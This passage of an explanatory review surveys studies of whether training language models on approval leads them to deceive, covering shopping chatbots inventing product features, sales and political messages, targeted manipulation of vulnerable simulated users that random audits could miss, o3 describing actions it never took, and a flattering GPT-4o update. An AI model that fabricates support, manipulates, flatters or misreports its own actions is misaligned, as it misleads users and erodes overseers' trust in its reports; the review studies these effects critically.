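The programming task also had a better control run than the reading task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, correctness rose, false approval rose much less than under the two-test reward, and evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. Both rewards applied to the whole program and differed only in how many tests it had to pass, whereas the control in the reading task stopped rewarding part of what the evaluators judged. The programming comparison is therefore more direct evidence that the weak check was the cause, although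 it rests on only 160 problems.

Chandna and colleagues found missing text in this half of the experiment too. The training code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened about 30% of them, a much less severe cut than in the reading task. The code also limited the model's own programs to 384 tokens, which is too short for some of the reference solutions and may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues suspect these limits explain part of the effect but doubt they explain most of it. They did not retrain the programming model, so we don't know how large the rise would be with complete descriptions.

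### Advice to shoppers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot had a table with each product's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The shopper had one essential requirement, such as a television that plays 3D movies, but couldn't see the table, so the chatbot could invent support for its advice.

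The approval came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that simulated a customer choosing which of two shops had given more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these choices for each kind of advice and trained the chatbots on them with both PPO and direct preference optimisation. In the ordinary version, the simulated customer judged the service right after the conversation. In the "hindsight" version, the customer first found out whether the product met the requirement.

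The team scored each purchase to measure how good the advice was. A product without the essential feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, the cheapest suitable product scored 1, and more expensive suitable products scored between 0 and 1. After PPO training on immediate feedback, simulated customers of the Llama-2-7B chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases scored −0.71 on average. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchases scored 0.18.

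The team then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

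At the end of the conversation, people were about equally happy with both chatbots. A developer who collected ratings at that point would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. Satisfaction differed only after buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, which they could not check beforehand.

This study has two weaknesses as evidence about approval training. The participants never used the model from before training, so the results compare two kinds of feedback and don't measure how much ordinary approval training worsened outcomes for real people. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies generated in advance. Ten people read the same replies in each scenario, so the published p-values, some as small as 4 in 100 million, probably overstate the certainty of the results.

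The printed conversations include clear cases of fabricated support. In one, the table didn't specify whether a $953 television could play 3D movies. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that all three televisions could and that this one was the cheapest, and the simulated shopper bought it. In another, the shopper wanted 8K resolution. The chatbot recommended a $1,010 television whose resolution was unspecified, claimed that it had 8K, and added that it could play 3D movies. The shopper hadn't asked about 3D, and according to the table, this television couldn't play it.

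Hindsight raises the chance that a false claim is exposed, $c$ in the earlier break-even calculation, but only for claims that the shopper can check after buying. One chatbot trained with hindsight told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The shopper bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks, so nothing that happened afterwards would have revealed the overpayment.

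### How often the shopping chatbots made false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, counted the false claims made by models trained on immediate feedback in the earlier project. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no concern for the truth.

They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature that the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information about it in the table. Another language model then classified what the chatbot claimed. The figures are the shares of Llama-3-8B's answers that claimed the product had the feature:

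| What the chatbot's table showed | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The chatbots made false claims far more often after training. Missing input might explain the false claims in the reading-comprehension experiment, but it can't here, because these chatbots had the whole table. After training, they contradicted it in about two thirds of the cases where the feature was absent. The rater was again a simulated customer who couldn't see the table. The task also makes one false claim unusually attractive, because every customer hopes to hear that the cheapest product is good enough.

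Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the table gave no information about the feature than when it showed that the feature was missing. This depends on the measure used. The rise when information was absent was larger in percentage points (64 against 56) and in the odds ratios they tested, but smaller as a multiple of the starting rate (about fourfold against almost sixfold).

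They also checked whether the models had lost track of the facts. They put each claim to the model as a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. After training, the models' claims were much less closely related to these beliefs, but the beliefs seemed to stay about as accurate as before, much as in Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models.

Another of their analyses bears on whether the inventions became more convincing. They estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the purchase score:

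| Kind of misleading language | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Paltering (true statements that mislead, much like cherry-picking) | −0.49 | −0.89 |

An answer with an unverified claim harmed purchasing decisions about as much after training as before, which suggests that inventions had not become much more convincing. Selective truth became more harmful and more common. These are correlations, however, and the category of unverified claims includes any confident assertion without evidence, not just fabricated support. Human judges also disagreed about which answers belong in these categories, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

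The effect was much weaker outside the shopping scenarios. Liang and colleagues report that unverified claims rose by 55.6% in those scenarios, but by about 9.4% on a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other kinds of assistant, and by 4.2% on political questions. A model that learns to invent product features to please shoppers doesn't necessarily start inventing evidence in all its other tasks.

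### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, each of whom picked the message they preferred.

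One training method had the model imitate the messages that won the majority. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to be truthful. The audience read only the messages, so it couldn't compare them with the source.

GPT-4o then compared messages about 1,024 new items per task with the original texts and flagged the false ones:

| Messages flagged as false | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Imitating winners and predicting comments |
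|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| News posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the raw counts. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media refers to a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 pitches to about 27. Llama's news posts became more accurate with both methods.

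Some of the flagged content is fabricated support. A pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Other errors look more like carelessness. One post gave a death toll of 80 for a bombing that, according to the article, killed at least 78 people, and the higher figure seems unlikely to win over readers. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric, which rose in both models, but populist statements aren't necessarily false.

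The results changed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story. False content in sales pitches still rose, by an average of 18% in relative terms. In campaign statements it did not change on average, and in news posts it fell in three of the four training runs. Whether training on approval rewards invention may therefore depend on the audience, even when the same language model plays each audience.

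In one test, real people compared product descriptions from the original Llama model and from the version that had also learned from comments. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so training on simulated approval had raised human approval too. False claims can't account for much of this gain unless GPT-4o missed most of them. It flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions. Even if each flagged description had won every comparison instead of half of them, that would have added 1.3 percentage points, and the trained model was 6.2 points above an even split.

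The increases are far smaller than in the shopping experiments. One likely reason is that no reader of a sales pitch had asked for a particular feature, so the writer could please the audience with livelier prose. The training also made only one pass through the winning messages.

### Political conversations with 77,000 people

The largest experiment, which used human reactions throughout, is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Each person rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation.

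The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. They then used this reward model to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This best-of-N selection optimised for changes of opinion, which differ from approval because a person can like an answer without being persuaded by it.

With two open Llama models, selection made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points and added about one factual claim per conversation. GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

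This fits the idea that optimising for people's reactions reduces accuracy somewhat, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the false claims were what made the models persuasive. In one condition they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the same instructions without fabrication, but persuasion didn't improve; the estimate was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all conditions, conversations with more claims were more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the team found no evidence that the number of inaccurate ones affected persuasion.

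They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product. People responded to the quantity of information, and a model that makes more claims may make more false ones. Naboulsi's trained checkpoints likewise seemed to invent more citations mainly because they cited more. A reward for persuasion could then increase false claims even though a false claim persuades no better than a true one. The test of deliberate fabrication was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated and so had little chance of changing how persuasive it was.

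Learning from persuasive conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the team trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, with no clear effect on persuasion.

Participants had no source text to compare the claims with, and the conversations lasted only nine minutes on average. The fact-checks also measured more than fabricated support, since a claim could fail because the model invented it, got a real figure wrong or gave outdated information.

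### Training on feedback from users

Most approval training relies on paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Users may be more likely to approve of false answers, because they care what the answer is and nobody has screened them for carelessness.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) simulated users and trained models on their feedback. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Manipulation and deception include much more than fabricating evidence, so the study supports the general concern that training on human approval teaches deception more than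 the specific concern that it teaches fabrication.

Because the deception is targeted, anyone counting fabrications could miss it. Suppose a model deceives every user in the vulnerable 2% and nobody else. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to see only two cases, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Screened evaluators like those in the reading-comprehension experiment might never see any.

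Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading-comprehension experiment by Chandna and colleagues. They treat it as established that optimising for users' feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people. Their doubts are about ordinary training on paid raters' judgements, so Williams and Carroll's results don't settle the dispute.

### Invented actions in deployed models

Outsiders can't rerun the training of a commercial chatbot, so most evidence about deployed systems is what people noticed while using them. The best-known example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research group, tested a pre-release version and reported that it often described actions it had not taken, such as running Python code when it had no tool to do so. After the release, *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted similar complaints, including one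 from a user who found that o3 kept trying to put fabricated information into email drafts.

A report of a calculation that was never run is a kind of fabricated support, because it gives the user a reason to trust the result. The user can sometimes check the result by repeating the calculation, but generally can't check whether the model ran it unless the software displays a record of the model's actions.

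Approval training could produce this behaviour. A rater who can't see what the model did may prefer an answer that mentions a successful test run. But other explanations fit the same observations:

- OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, invented actions could become more common without any human approval, as unsupported claims did in the medical experiment.
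- The model may be imitating people. In one case, o3 gave the impression that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The user would have preferred the truth, so it is hard to see how approval would have rewarded the claim. A person with the same task, however, might well have written that sentence truthfully.
- A model may have no record of its earlier reasoning when a user asks how it reached an answer. If it tries to explain anyway, it has to make something up.

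User complaints also can't show how often a model fabricates evidence. People share striking failures and rarely mention conversations that went well, and they scrutinize a new model more than an old one. Even if we had a reliable rate for o3, we would need to compare it with the rate for the same model before approval training.

The political persuasion experiment better compares deployed models, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4o the same task. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from the later stages of training. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. More approval training could explain the result, but so could new example answers or a preference for longer replies.

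Developers can trace a change in behaviour more directly, because they know which rewards they added. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. This account doesn't show that approval training also leads to invented evidence. To show that, a developer would have to count fabrications in versions of a model saved before and after approval training, then repeat the training without the suspected reward and count again.
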